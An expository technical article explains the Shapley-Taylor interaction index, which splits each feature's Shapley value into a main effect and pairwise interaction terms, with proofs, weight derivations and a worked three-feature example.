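# The Shapley-Taylor index: splitting a Shapley value into a main effect and pairwise interaction terms

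## Shapley values and mixed differences

The Shapley-Taylor index explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It is a feature attribution method, which means it divides the prediction among the model's inputs, or features. The features might be the words in a film review, for a model that scores sentiment, or facts about a house and its neighbourhood, for a model that estimates prices. The Shapley value, a widely used attribution method, gives each feature one number that mixes the feature's effect by itself with its effect in combination with others. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed a way to report the two separately. At order 2, the simplest version that goes beyond the Shapley value, each feature gets a main effect and each pair of features gets an interaction term.

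The index combines two older ideas, the Shapley value and the mixed difference. The mixed difference measures how much the effect of one feature changes when another feature is present.

### From a model to a set function

A trained model takes a complete list of feature values and returns a number. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work together might divide what they earn. Computing it requires a number for every subset of the players. A model does not supply these numbers by default, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, so anyone who wants Shapley values must first build a game from the model.

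N is the set of all features, and n is the number of features. The set function F maps each subset S of N to the model's output when the features in S are present and the others are absent. N has 2ⁿ subsets, so F has 8,192 values for a house-price model with 13 features.

A present feature keeps its value from the input being explained. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so the simplest way to represent an absent feature is to use its value from a baseline, a fixed set of stand-in values. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) writes this as a mixed input in which feature i takes its actual value if i is in S and its baseline value if not. F(S) is the model's output at that mixed input. Dhamdhere and colleagues also used baselines. They removed a word by setting its embedding (the vector of numbers that represents the word inside the model) to zero, and removed a feature of a house by replacing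 it with its average over the training data.

The alternative is to average over the absent features. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the formula F(S) = E[f(x restricted to S, X outside S)], which means holding the present features at their actual values, drawing the rest from the data, and taking the mean output. This is marginal averaging, which draws the absent features without regard to the present ones. Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that agree with the present values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls these two averages by far the most popular choices. F(∅), the output with every feature absent, is the model's mean prediction under both.

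The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a model returns its first feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and in the data x₂ is always a copy of x₁, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), marginal averaging gives F({2}) = 1/2, the same as F(∅), because the model doesn't use x₂. Conditional averaging gives F({2}) = 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. *InstaSHAP* (2025) prefers conditional averaging, arguing that baselines and marginal averages put too much weight on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistics of the data. But baselines and marginal averages work directly on the model, while conditional averages usually require fitting further models. An analyst who wants to know what the model computes has good reason to use a baseline or marginal average.

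The mathematics below holds however F was constructed, although the choice of baseline affects the index's main effects. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats all such set functions as cooperative games, with features as players and subsets of features as coalitions. Game theorists usually also require the empty coalition to have value zero. Subtracting F(∅) from every value achieves this and leaves all differences between values of F unchanged.

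### The Shapley value and its axioms

Let T be a set of features that does not contain i. The marginal contribution of i in the context T is F(T∪i) − F(T), the change in output from adding i to T. (T∪i is short for T∪{i}, and T∪ij for T∪{i, j}.) In a nonlinear model this change varies with the context, so a single score for i has to average it over contexts in some way.

The Shapley value takes its average from a random process. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value of i is its mean credit over all n! orderings. Grouping the orderings by the set T that happens to precede i gives the formula

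φ(i) = Σ w(t) · [F(T∪i) − F(T)], with w(t) = t! (n − t − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over all contexts T without i, and t is the number of features in T. The weight counts orderings: the members of T can arrive in t! different orders before i, and the remaining features in (n − t − 1)! orders after it.

These weights give each context size from 0 to n − 1 a total of 1/n, split equally among the contexts of that size. With 13 features, the empty context has a weight of 1/13, while each of the 924 contexts of size six has a weight of 1/12,012. A feature's effect when added first or last therefore counts far more than its effect in any one context of intermediate size.

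*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives a small example that shows why one would want this average and not some other. Three features have F(∅) = 0, F({1}) = 1, F({2}) = 2, F({3}) = 4, F({1,2}) = 3, F({1,3}) = 5, F({2,3}) = 7 and F({1,2,3}) = 8. A naive score for each feature is the average output of all sets that contain it, which gives 4.25, 5 and 6. These scores add up to 15.25, although the output of all three features together is only 8. A feature's naive score also depends on the strength of the other features. Feature 1 adds exactly 1 to every context, yet if feature 2 became stronger and raised the output of every set containing it by 3, the naive score of feature 1 would rise from 4.25 to 5.75. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8, and feature 1's value would stay at 1 after that change to feature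 2.

Four requirements, or axioms, state in general terms what the naive score gets wrong and what else a fair division should respect:

- Efficiency: the values of all features sum to F(N) − F(∅), the difference between the actual prediction and the output with everything absent.
- Symmetry: if F(T∪i) = F(T∪j) for every context T that contains neither i nor j, then i and j have equal values.
- Linearity: if one set function is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
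- Dummy: if a feature adds the same amount to every context, its value is that amount.

Many papers use "dummy" for the weaker condition that a feature has a value of zero if it never changes the output. Gevaert and Saeys call this condition the null axiom to distinguish the two.

The Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies all four axioms. The short proof requires the pure interactions introduced further down. Uniqueness holds only for a given set function F. In the example of the copied feature, marginal averaging gives Shapley values of 1/2 and 0, and conditional averaging gives 1/4 and 1/4. Both pairs satisfy every axiom, each for its own set function. Gevaert and Saeys cite earlier work that found methods that satisfy the same axioms but contradict one another in practice.

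### Two functions with the same Shapley values

Suppose one model computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes 2·x₁·x₂. For both, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Features present | x₁ + x₂ | 2·x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| feature 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

In the sum, each feature adds 1 whether it arrives first or second, so both Shapley values are 1. In the product, the first feature to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 2. Each feature is second in half of the orderings, so both Shapley values are again 1. In both models, the two features are interchangeable and together add 2, so symmetry and efficiency require both values to be 1.

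But removing feature 2 lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and the product to 0. Someone who has only the two Shapley values can't tell which will happen.

The same mixing can give credit to a feature that does nothing alone. In an example from *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), feature 1 alone produces an output of x₁, feature 2 alone produces 0, and the two together produce x₁ + I, where I is the extra output that appears only when both are present. The Shapley values are x₁ + I/2 for feature 1 and I/2 for feature 2, and nothing in these scores distinguishes feature 2's share of I from an effect of its own. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) had already objected, for games in general, that a value gives the average worth a player adds but does not explain why a player's value is large.

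### Mixed differences for pairs

To detect what separates the product from the sum, compare the contribution of i when j is present with its contribution when j is absent. For a context T that contains neither, the mixed difference is

δᵢⱼF(T) = F(T∪ij) − F(T∪i) − F(T∪j) + F(T).

The mixed difference equals [F(T∪ij) − F(T∪j)] − [F(T∪i) − F(T)], which is the change that j makes to the contribution of i. It is symmetric in i and j, so it is also the change that i makes to the contribution of j. In the empty context, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum and 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 for the product.

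A positive mixed difference means that the features reinforce each other, adding more together than the sum of their separate contributions. A negative one means that they overlap, so each adds less once the other is included. For the copied feature, the mixed difference under conditional averaging is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2, because either copy carries all the information and the second adds nothing. Under marginal averaging it is zero. An interaction in F can therefore come from the data as well as from the model's formula.

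This reading of the sign assumes that the features raise the output. Suppose each of two features alone lowers the output from 0 to −1, and both together also lower it to −1. The features overlap, yet the mixed difference is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. It is safer to read the sign together with the signs of the separate contributions.

The mixed difference can also vary with the context, and can even change sign. Let F be a majority vote of three features, equal to 1 when at least two of them are present and 0 otherwise. With feature 3 absent, a majority requires both features 1 and 2, and their mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With feature 3 present, either of them is enough to complete a majority, so the mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Whether these two features reinforce each other or overlap therefore depends on what else is present. Grabisch and Roubens argued that a measure of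 interaction has to consider the effect of i and j when they join other players, as well as comparing F({i, j}) with F({i}) and F({j}). Any single number for a pair must then give each context some weight, and the rival indices differ largely in these weights.

The mixed difference is the discrete counterpart of the second mixed partial derivative, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how the slope in one direction changes with movement in another. For a smooth model with two features and a baseline, the mixed difference at the empty set equals the integral of that derivative over the rectangle between the baseline and the input. For 2·x₁·x₂, the derivative is 2 everywhere and the rectangle has an area of 1, so the mixed difference is again 2.

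A second link holds for any set function, even if the underlying model is not smooth. *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) extends F from sets to a function f on the cube of points (x₁, …, xₙ) with coordinates between 0 and 1. At each corner of the cube, f equals F for the set of features with coordinate 1, and f is linear in each variable separately. The value f(x) is the expected value of F when each feature i is present independently with probability xᵢ. Because f is linear in each variable, its slope along xᵢ is f with xᵢ = 1 minus f with xᵢ = 0. Applying the same step to xⱼ gives the second mixed partial derivative, which at the corner for the set T equals δᵢⱼF(T) exactly.

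For the majority vote, the extension is

f = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.

Its derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is 1 − 2x₃. As before, this equals 1 when feature 3 is absent and −1 when it is present, and it is 0 when feature 3 is present with probability 1/2. Owen's extension also gives the Shapley value of feature i, as the integral of the slope along xᵢ over the diagonal of the cube, where every feature is present with the same probability t and t runs from 0 to 1. For feature 1 of the majority vote, the slope on the diagonal is 2t − 2t², and its integral is 1/3, an equal share of the output of 1.

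### Mixed differences for larger sets

The step from one feature to two can be repeated. For three features, ask how much the mixed difference of i and j changes when k joins the context:

δᵢⱼₖF(T) = δᵢⱼF(T∪k) − δᵢⱼF(T).

In the majority vote this is −1 − 1 = −2. It makes no difference which of the three features comes last, since the same eight values of F appear with the same signs each time. For a set S of any size, with s members, and a context T that shares none of them, the general formula is

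δ_S F(T) = Σ (−1)^(s − w) · F(T∪W),

where the sum runs over all subsets W of S and w is the number of features in W. A set with one member gives the marginal contribution, and a set with two gives the mixed difference of a pair.

Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal warn in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that three features can interact even when their three-way mixed difference is zero. A zero means that there is no simultaneous interaction of all three, so the third feature doesn't change the mixed difference of the other two, which may still be large. In the function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, for example, every pair interacts, but the three-way mixed difference is zero.

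### Pure interactions and Möbius coefficients

A pure interaction on a set T is a set function that equals a constant c when all members of T are present and zero when any of them is missing. When c = 1, game theorists call it a unanimity function, written u_T. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare a pure interaction to a regression model with a single term, the product of all the features in T, with coefficient c. For example, 2·x₁·x₂ is a pure interaction on {1, 2} with c = 2. If T has only one member, the function is still called an interaction, but it is just the separate effect of that feature.

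Every set function is a sum of pure interactions, and in only one way. To see this, look for weights a(T) such that, for every S,

F(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

Begin with the empty set, where the equation reads a(∅) = F(∅). Next take a single feature: F({i}) = a(∅) + a({i}), so a({i}) must be F({i}) − F(∅). Then take the pairs, and so on upward. At each set S all the weights for smaller sets are already fixed, and a(S) has to be whatever remains:

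a(S) = F(S) − Σ a(T), summed over all T strictly inside S.

Each step has exactly one solution, so the weights exist and are unique. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) uses this recursion as the definition. Each term is what a set produces beyond what its smaller subsets already account for.

The weights are the Möbius coefficients of F, which game theorists also call Harsanyi dividends. For a pair, the recursion gives a({i, j}) = F({i, j}) − F({i}) − F({j}) + F(∅), which is the mixed difference at the empty set. The same holds for sets of every size, so a(S) = δ_S F(∅). The Möbius coefficients are also the coefficients of Owen's polynomial, as Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens show in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, so we can read them directly off a formula. The sum x₁ + x₂ has coefficients of 1 on each feature and 0 on the pair. The product has 0 on each feature and 2 on the pair.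 The majority vote has 0 on each feature, 1 on each pair and −2 on the triple.

In the example from Gevaert and Saeys, the coefficients of the single features are 1, 2 and 4, the pair {2, 3} has a coefficient of 1, and all other coefficients are zero. The eight outputs in the table therefore come from a simple function with three separate effects and one interaction.

The coefficients also explain why mixed differences depend on the context. For any S and T without common members,

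δ_S F(T) = Σ a(S∪L), summed over all subsets L of T.

The mixed difference of a pair in a given context is the pair's own coefficient plus the coefficient of every larger set made up of the pair and some features of the context. In the majority vote, features 1 and 2 have a mixed difference of 1 in the empty context. Adding feature 3 to the context adds the triple's coefficient of −2, so the mixed difference becomes −1. If every larger set that includes the pair has a coefficient of zero, the mixed difference is the same in every context, and the choice of weights for the contexts doesn't matter.

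### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

For a pure interaction on T with constant 1, the output stays at 0 as features are added one by one, until the last member of T raises it to 1 and is credited with the whole increase. Each of the t members of T is equally likely to be last in a random ordering, so each has a Shapley value of 1/t. Features outside T have a Shapley value of 0.

The four axioms lead to the same result without any orderings. A feature outside T never changes the output, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal values, and by efficiency those values sum to 1. Linearity then extends the result from pure interactions to every set function, since every set function is a sum of them. This is the uniqueness proof promised above, in the form in which Gevaert and Saeys present it, and it yields a second formula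 for the Shapley value:

φ(i) = Σ a(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members. The Shapley value of i is therefore its own coefficient a({i}), plus half the coefficient of every pair that includes i, plus a third of the coefficient of every such triple, and so on. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives the same weights by expanding each marginal contribution into the Möbius coefficients of the sets that involve i.

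The formula makes the earlier examples easy to check. For x₁ + x₂, each feature gets 1 from its own coefficient. For 2·x₁·x₂, each gets half of 2, which is 1. In the majority vote, each feature belongs to two pairs and to the triple, so it gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. In the example from Gevaert and Saeys, features 2 and 3 split the interaction of 1 equally, which raises their values from 2 to 2.5 and from 4 to 4.5.

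Dividing each coefficient equally among the members of its set is a choice. *Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of attributions, the Harsanyi set, that allows other weights. As long as the weights are non-negative and sum to 1 within each set, the attributions still add up to F(N) − F(∅). An analyst with a reason to favour one feature over another, for instance because it comes first in time, could use unequal weights and keep efficiency, but would violate symmetry. No choice of weights recovers the distinction between separate and joint effects, because each feature still receives a single sum.

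### From Shapley to indices of interaction

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953. According to Sobolev's encyclopedia article *Shapley value*, he used three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covered players who have no influence on the outcome. He proved uniqueness for superadditive games, where two separate groups never lose by combining. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* later gave a simpler proof of uniqueness.

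The study of interaction started later. Fujimoto and colleagues say the first attempt was probably Owen's work of 1972, which contained the multilinear extension and an index for pairs of players, defined as a weighted average of their mixed differences over all contexts. The index seems to have had little effect, since Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it some twenty years later while working on decisions with several criteria. Grabisch then extended it from pairs to sets of any size. When he and Roubens supplied axioms for it in 1999, they overlooked Owen's work and wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had considered interaction in cooperative game theory.

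The result, now known as the Shapley interaction index, gives equal total weight to every context size, as the Shapley value does. Grabisch and Roubens derived it from linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a recursive axiom. For a pair, the recursive axiom sets the interaction of i and j equal to the value of i in a game where j is always present, minus its value in a game where j is always absent. The four axioms do not include efficiency. The index for single players is the Shapley value, and the Shapley values already sum to F(N) − F(∅), so adding the interaction terms generally makes the total too large or too small. Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced the recursive axiom with efficiency.

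## How the index is defined and how it splits a Shapley value

Efficiency fixes the sum of all the terms, so the pair terms have to be taken out of the single-feature scores. In the index of Dhamdhere and colleagues, each feature's score keeps only the effect the feature has by itself, and its effects in combination with other features go into the pair terms.

### Main effects and pair terms

At order 2, the main effect of feature i is

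M(i) = F({i}) − F(∅),

the change in output when i joins an otherwise empty input. This is i's marginal contribution in a single context, and it takes only two values of F to compute.

Like the Shapley value, the pair term I(i, j) is an average over all n! orderings of the features. For each ordering, we take the mixed difference δᵢⱼF(P), where P is the set of features that come before both i and j.

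The context P contains only the features that arrive before both i and j, so it excludes any that arrive between them. Suppose five features arrive in the order 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. For features 1 and 2, the context is {4}, because feature 5 arrives after feature 2. For features 1 and 3 it is {2, 4, 5}, and for features 2 and 4 it is empty. Each ordering therefore gives one mixed difference for every pair, computed in that pair's context.

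With only two features, nothing can come before both, so the pair term is the mixed difference in the empty context. This term distinguishes the previous section's two models, which have the same Shapley values. The main effects are both 1 and the pair term is 0 for x₁ + x₂, while the main effects are both 0 and the pair term is 2 for 2·x₁·x₂.

An order-2 explanation has n main effects and n(n − 1)/2 pair terms. The house-price model has 13 features, so its explanation has 91 numbers, compared with 13 Shapley values.

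A pair term averages over many contexts, while a main effect uses only the empty one. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) argue in *Faith-Shap* that a single-feature term should also reflect what the feature does in larger groups, and that leaving this out makes both the main effects and the pair terms less faithful to the model. This objection is strong for a function like the majority vote, where no feature does anything alone and every main effect is zero. However, using only the empty context keeps interactions with other features out of the main effect, and anyone can check the main effect by running the model with one feature present. The pair terms still account for what the feature does in larger groups.

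### Explanations of any order

The definition extends to any order of explanation k from 1 to n. Let S be a set of features.

- If S has fewer than k members, its term is δ_S F(∅), the mixed difference of the whole set in the empty context.
- If S has exactly k members, its term is the mean over all orderings of δ_S F(P), where P is now the set of features that come before every member of S.
- If S has more than k members, it gets no term.

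The index gives a term to each set of up to k features, but averages over contexts only the terms for sets of size k. At k = 1 these sets are the single features, and averaging a feature's marginal contribution over the features that come before it gives its Shapley value. At k = 3 the main effects are the same as at k = 2, but each pair term becomes the mixed difference in the empty context, and only the triple terms are averaged. At k = n the only set of size n is N itself, which leaves no other features to form a context, so every term is a Möbius coefficient.

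The term for a given pair can therefore change with the order k, so a pair term means little unless the order is stated with it. Tsai and colleagues count this dependence as an advantage over older indices. An efficient index distributes a fixed total, so its terms have to depend on which sets share that total. A higher order also makes the explanation longer. For 13 features, going from order 2 to order 3 adds 286 triples to the 91 terms.

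### The closed form and its weights

Averaging over orderings amounts to a weighted sum over contexts, and we can find the weights by counting. For a set S with k members and a context T with t members, none of them in S, the weight on T is the fraction of orderings in which T is exactly the set of features that come before all of S.

The members of T must fill the first t places, which they can do in t! ways. The next place must go to a member of S, because any other feature there would also come before all of S and would belong to the context. That leaves k choices. The remaining n − t − 1 features, including the rest of S, can follow in any order. The count is k · t! · (n − t − 1)!, and dividing it by n! gives the share of orderings:

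k · t! (n − t − 1)! / n! = (k/n) · 1/C(n − 1, t),

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t things out of n − 1. The term for a set S of size k is therefore

I(S) = (k/n) · Σ δ_S F(T) / C(n − 1, t),

summed over all contexts T that share no member with S.

At k = 1 these are the Shapley weights from the previous section. At higher orders each context has k times the Shapley weight, but there are fewer contexts because T must exclude k features instead of one. The weights sum to 1 because every ordering has exactly one set of features that comes before all of S. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) also note in *SHAP-IQ* that the top-order terms are true averages in this sense. Dhamdhere and colleagues derived the formula by a longer route. They wrote F as a sum of pure interactions, calculated the index for each, and used an integral to convert the Möbius coefficients back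 into mixed differences.

For a pair, each context of size t has a weight of (2/n)/C(n − 1, t), and there are C(n − 2, t) contexts of that size. Their total weight is

2(n − 1 − t) / (n(n − 1)).

A direct count gives the same result. The two features can occupy n(n − 1)/2 pairs of places in the ordering. The context has size t when the earlier feature is in place t + 1, which leaves n − 1 − t places for the later one. With four features, the weights are as follows.

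| Context size | Number of contexts | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The total weight on contexts of each size falls linearly as the size grows, so small contexts count most. On average, the context contains a third of the other features. For a pair in the 13-feature model, the empty context has a weight of 2/13, and the context with all 11 other features has a weight of 1/78.

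This uneven weighting can determine the sign of a pair term. In the majority vote, the mixed differences of 1 and −1 have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so each pair term is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The main effects are all zero, so the three pair terms sum to the whole output, 1.

In trained networks, too, the strength of an interaction can depend on the size of the context. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) averaged the mixed differences of pairs of image patches or table columns separately for each context size. In several image classifiers and two kinds of network for tabular data, the averages were usually large when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the features were present, and small when about half were. In a follow-up, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found the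 same pattern in vision transformers, language models and networks for 3D point clouds. For an input with many features, the order-2 index puts about 19% of a pair's weight on contexts with fewer than a tenth of the other features, and about 1% on contexts with more than nine tenths. An interaction between two patches that appears only when nearly the whole image is visible therefore adds very little to their pair term.

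The older Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe it by a different random process, which fuses i and j into a single player, puts the resulting n − 1 players in random order, and takes the mixed difference in the context of the players before the fused one. The fused player is equally likely to be in any position, so each context size has a total weight of 1/(n − 1), or 1/3 for each of the three sizes when n = 4.

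A formula labeled Shapley-Taylor in the literature may be for the Shapley interaction index instead, so it is worth checking. *TT-FSI* (2026) gives the weights of the Shapley interaction index under the Shapley-Taylor name, and *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* treats the two pairwise indices as one. For a pair of features, the weight of the empty context distinguishes them. It should be 2/n for the Shapley-Taylor index and 1/(n − 1) for the Shapley interaction index. Both weights are 1 when n = 2, so the test needs at least three features. When n = 3, the weights are 2/3 and 1/2.

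### Why the parts add up to the Shapley value

The central property of the order-2 index is that a feature's Shapley value equals its main effect plus half the sum of its pair terms:

φ(i) = M(i) + ½ · Σ I(i, j), summed over all other features j.

The proof starts with one ordering, in which the features j₁, j₂, …, jₘ arrive before i, in that order. For this ordering, the Shapley value uses what i adds after all m of them. If i had arrived first, it would have added M(i), and if it had arrived just after j₁, it would have added F({j₁, i}) − F({j₁}). The second amount minus the first is the mixed difference of i and j₁ in the empty context.

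The same holds at each later step. Moving i from just before a feature j to just after it changes i's contribution by the mixed difference of i and j, in the context of the features that arrived before j. If we move i step by step from the start of the ordering to its actual place, the intermediate contributions cancel, and what remains is

contribution of i = M(i) + one mixed difference for each feature j that arrives before i.

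Each mixed difference in this sum uses the features before j as its context. Because j arrives before i, these are exactly the features that come before both i and j, so the mixed difference is the value this ordering contributes to the pair term I(i, j).

Averaging over all orderings turns the left side into φ(i) and leaves M(i) unchanged, because M(i) is the same in every ordering. The mixed difference with a given j appears only in the orderings where j comes before i. Swapping i and j, with everything else left in place, turns each of these into a different ordering where i comes before j. The swap doesn't change the set of features that come before both, so the mixed difference stays the same. The two halves of the orderings therefore contribute equally to I(i, j), and the half where j comes first contributes ½ · I(i, j). Summing over all j gives the identity.

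The proof makes no assumption about F, so the model need not be smooth, and its interactions can involve any number of features. Because the identity holds for every model, it can't be evidence that the two parts describe a particular model well.

Efficiency follows at once. Add up the identity over all features. The left side is the sum of the Shapley values, F(N) − F(∅). On the right, each pair term appears twice with a factor of one half, once for each of its members. So

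F(N) − F(∅) = sum of all main effects + sum of all pair terms.

In every ordering, the features' contributions sum to F(N) − F(∅), even before averaging. Each contribution consists of the feature's main effect and its mixed differences with earlier features, so every pair appears once, in the contribution of the feature that arrives later.

A second proof uses the axioms and covers every order of explanation k. Dividing each term of the index equally among the features in its set, then adding up each feature's shares, gives one number per feature. These numbers satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency because the index itself satisfies versions of all four, as Dhamdhere and colleagues prove. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so each number must be the feature's Shapley value. It equals the feature's whole main effect plus half of each pair term that includes the feature,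 a third of each such triple term if k is 3 or more, and so on.

The telescoping proof also explains why the weights favour small contexts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, group the marginal contributions of i by context size and show that the average contribution in contexts of size t + 1 equals the average in contexts of size t plus the mean mixed difference of i with another feature in contexts of size t. A mixed difference in a context of size t therefore enters the average contribution at every size from t + 1 to n − 1. The Shapley value gives all n sizes equal weight, so this mixed difference counts n − 1 − t times, which is the factor in the weights for pairs. The count falls from n − 1 for the empty context to 1 for a context of size n − 2. Deng and colleagues (2021) give the identity in this form, with the mixed differences sorted by context size.

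The split can reveal interactions that cancel out in the Shapley value. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero even though it takes part in several interactions with different signs. In the function x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, the same as a feature the model doesn't use. The order-2 index also gives feature 1 a main effect of 0, but with pair terms of 1 with feature 2 and −1 with feature 3.

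### A worked example with three features

Let the input be (1, 1, 1), the baseline (0, 0, 0), and the model

F = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃.

The set function has eight values.

| Features present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The main effects are the outputs for single features minus F(∅), so they are 2, 1 and 0.

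For the pair of features 1 and 2 there are two contexts. With feature 3 absent, the mixed difference is 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3. With feature 3 present, it is 11 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 9. Feature 3 comes before both of the others in one third of the orderings, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the pair term is

I(1, 2) = 2/3 · 3 + 1/3 · 9 = 5.

Features 1 and 3 have a mixed difference of 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1 when feature 2 is absent and 11 − 6 − 1 + 1 = 5 when it is present, so their pair term is −2/3 + 5/3 = 1. Features 2 and 3 have a mixed difference of 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 when feature 1 is absent and 11 − 6 − 1 + 2 = 6 when it is present, so their pair term is 2.

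The identity now gives the Shapley values:

- φ(1) = 2 + (5 + 1)/2 = 5
- φ(2) = 1 + (5 + 2)/2 = 4.5
- φ(3) = 0 + (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5

The Shapley values sum to 11, the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the baseline. The main effects sum to 3 and the pair terms to 8, so together they also sum to 11.

Three features have only six orderings, so we can follow the proof through all of them. The next table shows the mixed difference each ordering gives for each pair, then the contribution of each feature.

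| Ordering | Pair 1, 2 | Pair 1, 3 | Pair 2, 3 | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 10 | −1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 9 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

In the last ordering, feature 1 arrives after both of the others and adds 10, made up of its main effect of 2, its interaction of −1 with feature 3 in the empty context, and its interaction of 9 with feature 2 when feature 3 is present. In the ordering 2, 3, 1 it also adds 10, but the parts are its main effect of 2, an interaction of 3 with feature 2, and an interaction of 5 with feature 3. In every row the three mixed differences sum to 8. Adding the main effects, which sum to 3, gives 11.

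The coefficients in the formula for F provide an independent check. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the members of its set, so feature 1 gets 2 + 3/2 − 1/2 + 6/3 = 5, as before. The appendix to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives a similar rule for the pair terms. The top-order term for a set of size s is the sum of a(T)/C(t, s) over every set T that contains it, where a(T) is the Möbius coefficient of T and t is the size of T. The triple contains three pairs, so the term for features 1 and 2 is 3 + 6/3 = 5. The triple's coefficient is split among the pairs because an order-2 explanation has no terms for larger sets. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) states the general rule that such coefficients go solely to the top-order terms.

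Unlike the Shapley values alone, the parts show how much of each feature's credit comes from interactions. Feature 3 has a Shapley value of 1.5 but a main effect of zero, so all of its credit comes from interactions with the other two features. Feature 2 has a Shapley value of 4.5, and its main effect accounts for only 1 of that.

The term for features 1 and 3 is positive, although the formula contains −x₁x₃. The two features work against each other when feature 2 is absent (an interaction of −1) and reinforce each other when it is present (an interaction of 5), and the average of these values under the index's weights is 1. The pair term alone doesn't show that the interaction changes sign.

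At order 3, the main effects stay at 2, 1 and 0. The pair terms become the mixed differences in the empty context, which are 3, −1 and 0. The triple gets a term of 6, and the total is still 11. Feature 1's Shapley value is now split as 2 + (3 − 1)/2 + 6/3 = 5. Its share of the three-way interaction now comes from a third of the triple term instead of from the pair terms.

### The Taylor series behind the name

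"Taylor" in the index's name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function using its value and derivatives at one point and leaves the error as a remainder. Here the function is Owen's multilinear extension f, the expected output when features are present at random.

The connection becomes clear if the random ordering comes from random arrival times. Give every feature an independent arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1, and sort the features by time. All orderings are then equally likely. At time p, each of the other features has already arrived with probability p. The earlier of i and j arrives at time p with density 2(1 − p), because either of them can be first and the other must arrive later. The expected mixed difference at that moment is the second mixed partial derivative of f at the point (p, …, p), so

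I(i, j) = ∫ 2(1 − p) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (p, …, p) dp, for p from 0 to 1.

In the example, the derivative for features 1 and 2 is 3 + 6x₃, which equals 3 + 6p on the diagonal. The integral of 2(1 − p)(3 + 6p) is 5, the same pair term as before. The factor 2(1 − p) is the continuous counterpart of the weights that decrease as the context grows.

Now let g(p) = f(p, …, p), the expected output when every feature is present with probability p. It starts at g(0) = F(∅) and ends at g(1) = F(N). A first-order Taylor expansion at 0, with its remainder, reads

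F(N) − F(∅) = g′(0) + ∫ (1 − p) g″(p) dp.

The slope g′(0) is the sum of the main effects. Since f is linear in each variable separately, g″ contains only mixed derivatives, and each pair appears twice, so the remainder is the sum of the pair terms. The three-feature model has g(p) = 3p + 2p² + 6p³, so the slope at 0 is 3 and the remainder is the integral of (1 − p)(4 + 36p) from 0 to 1, which is 8.

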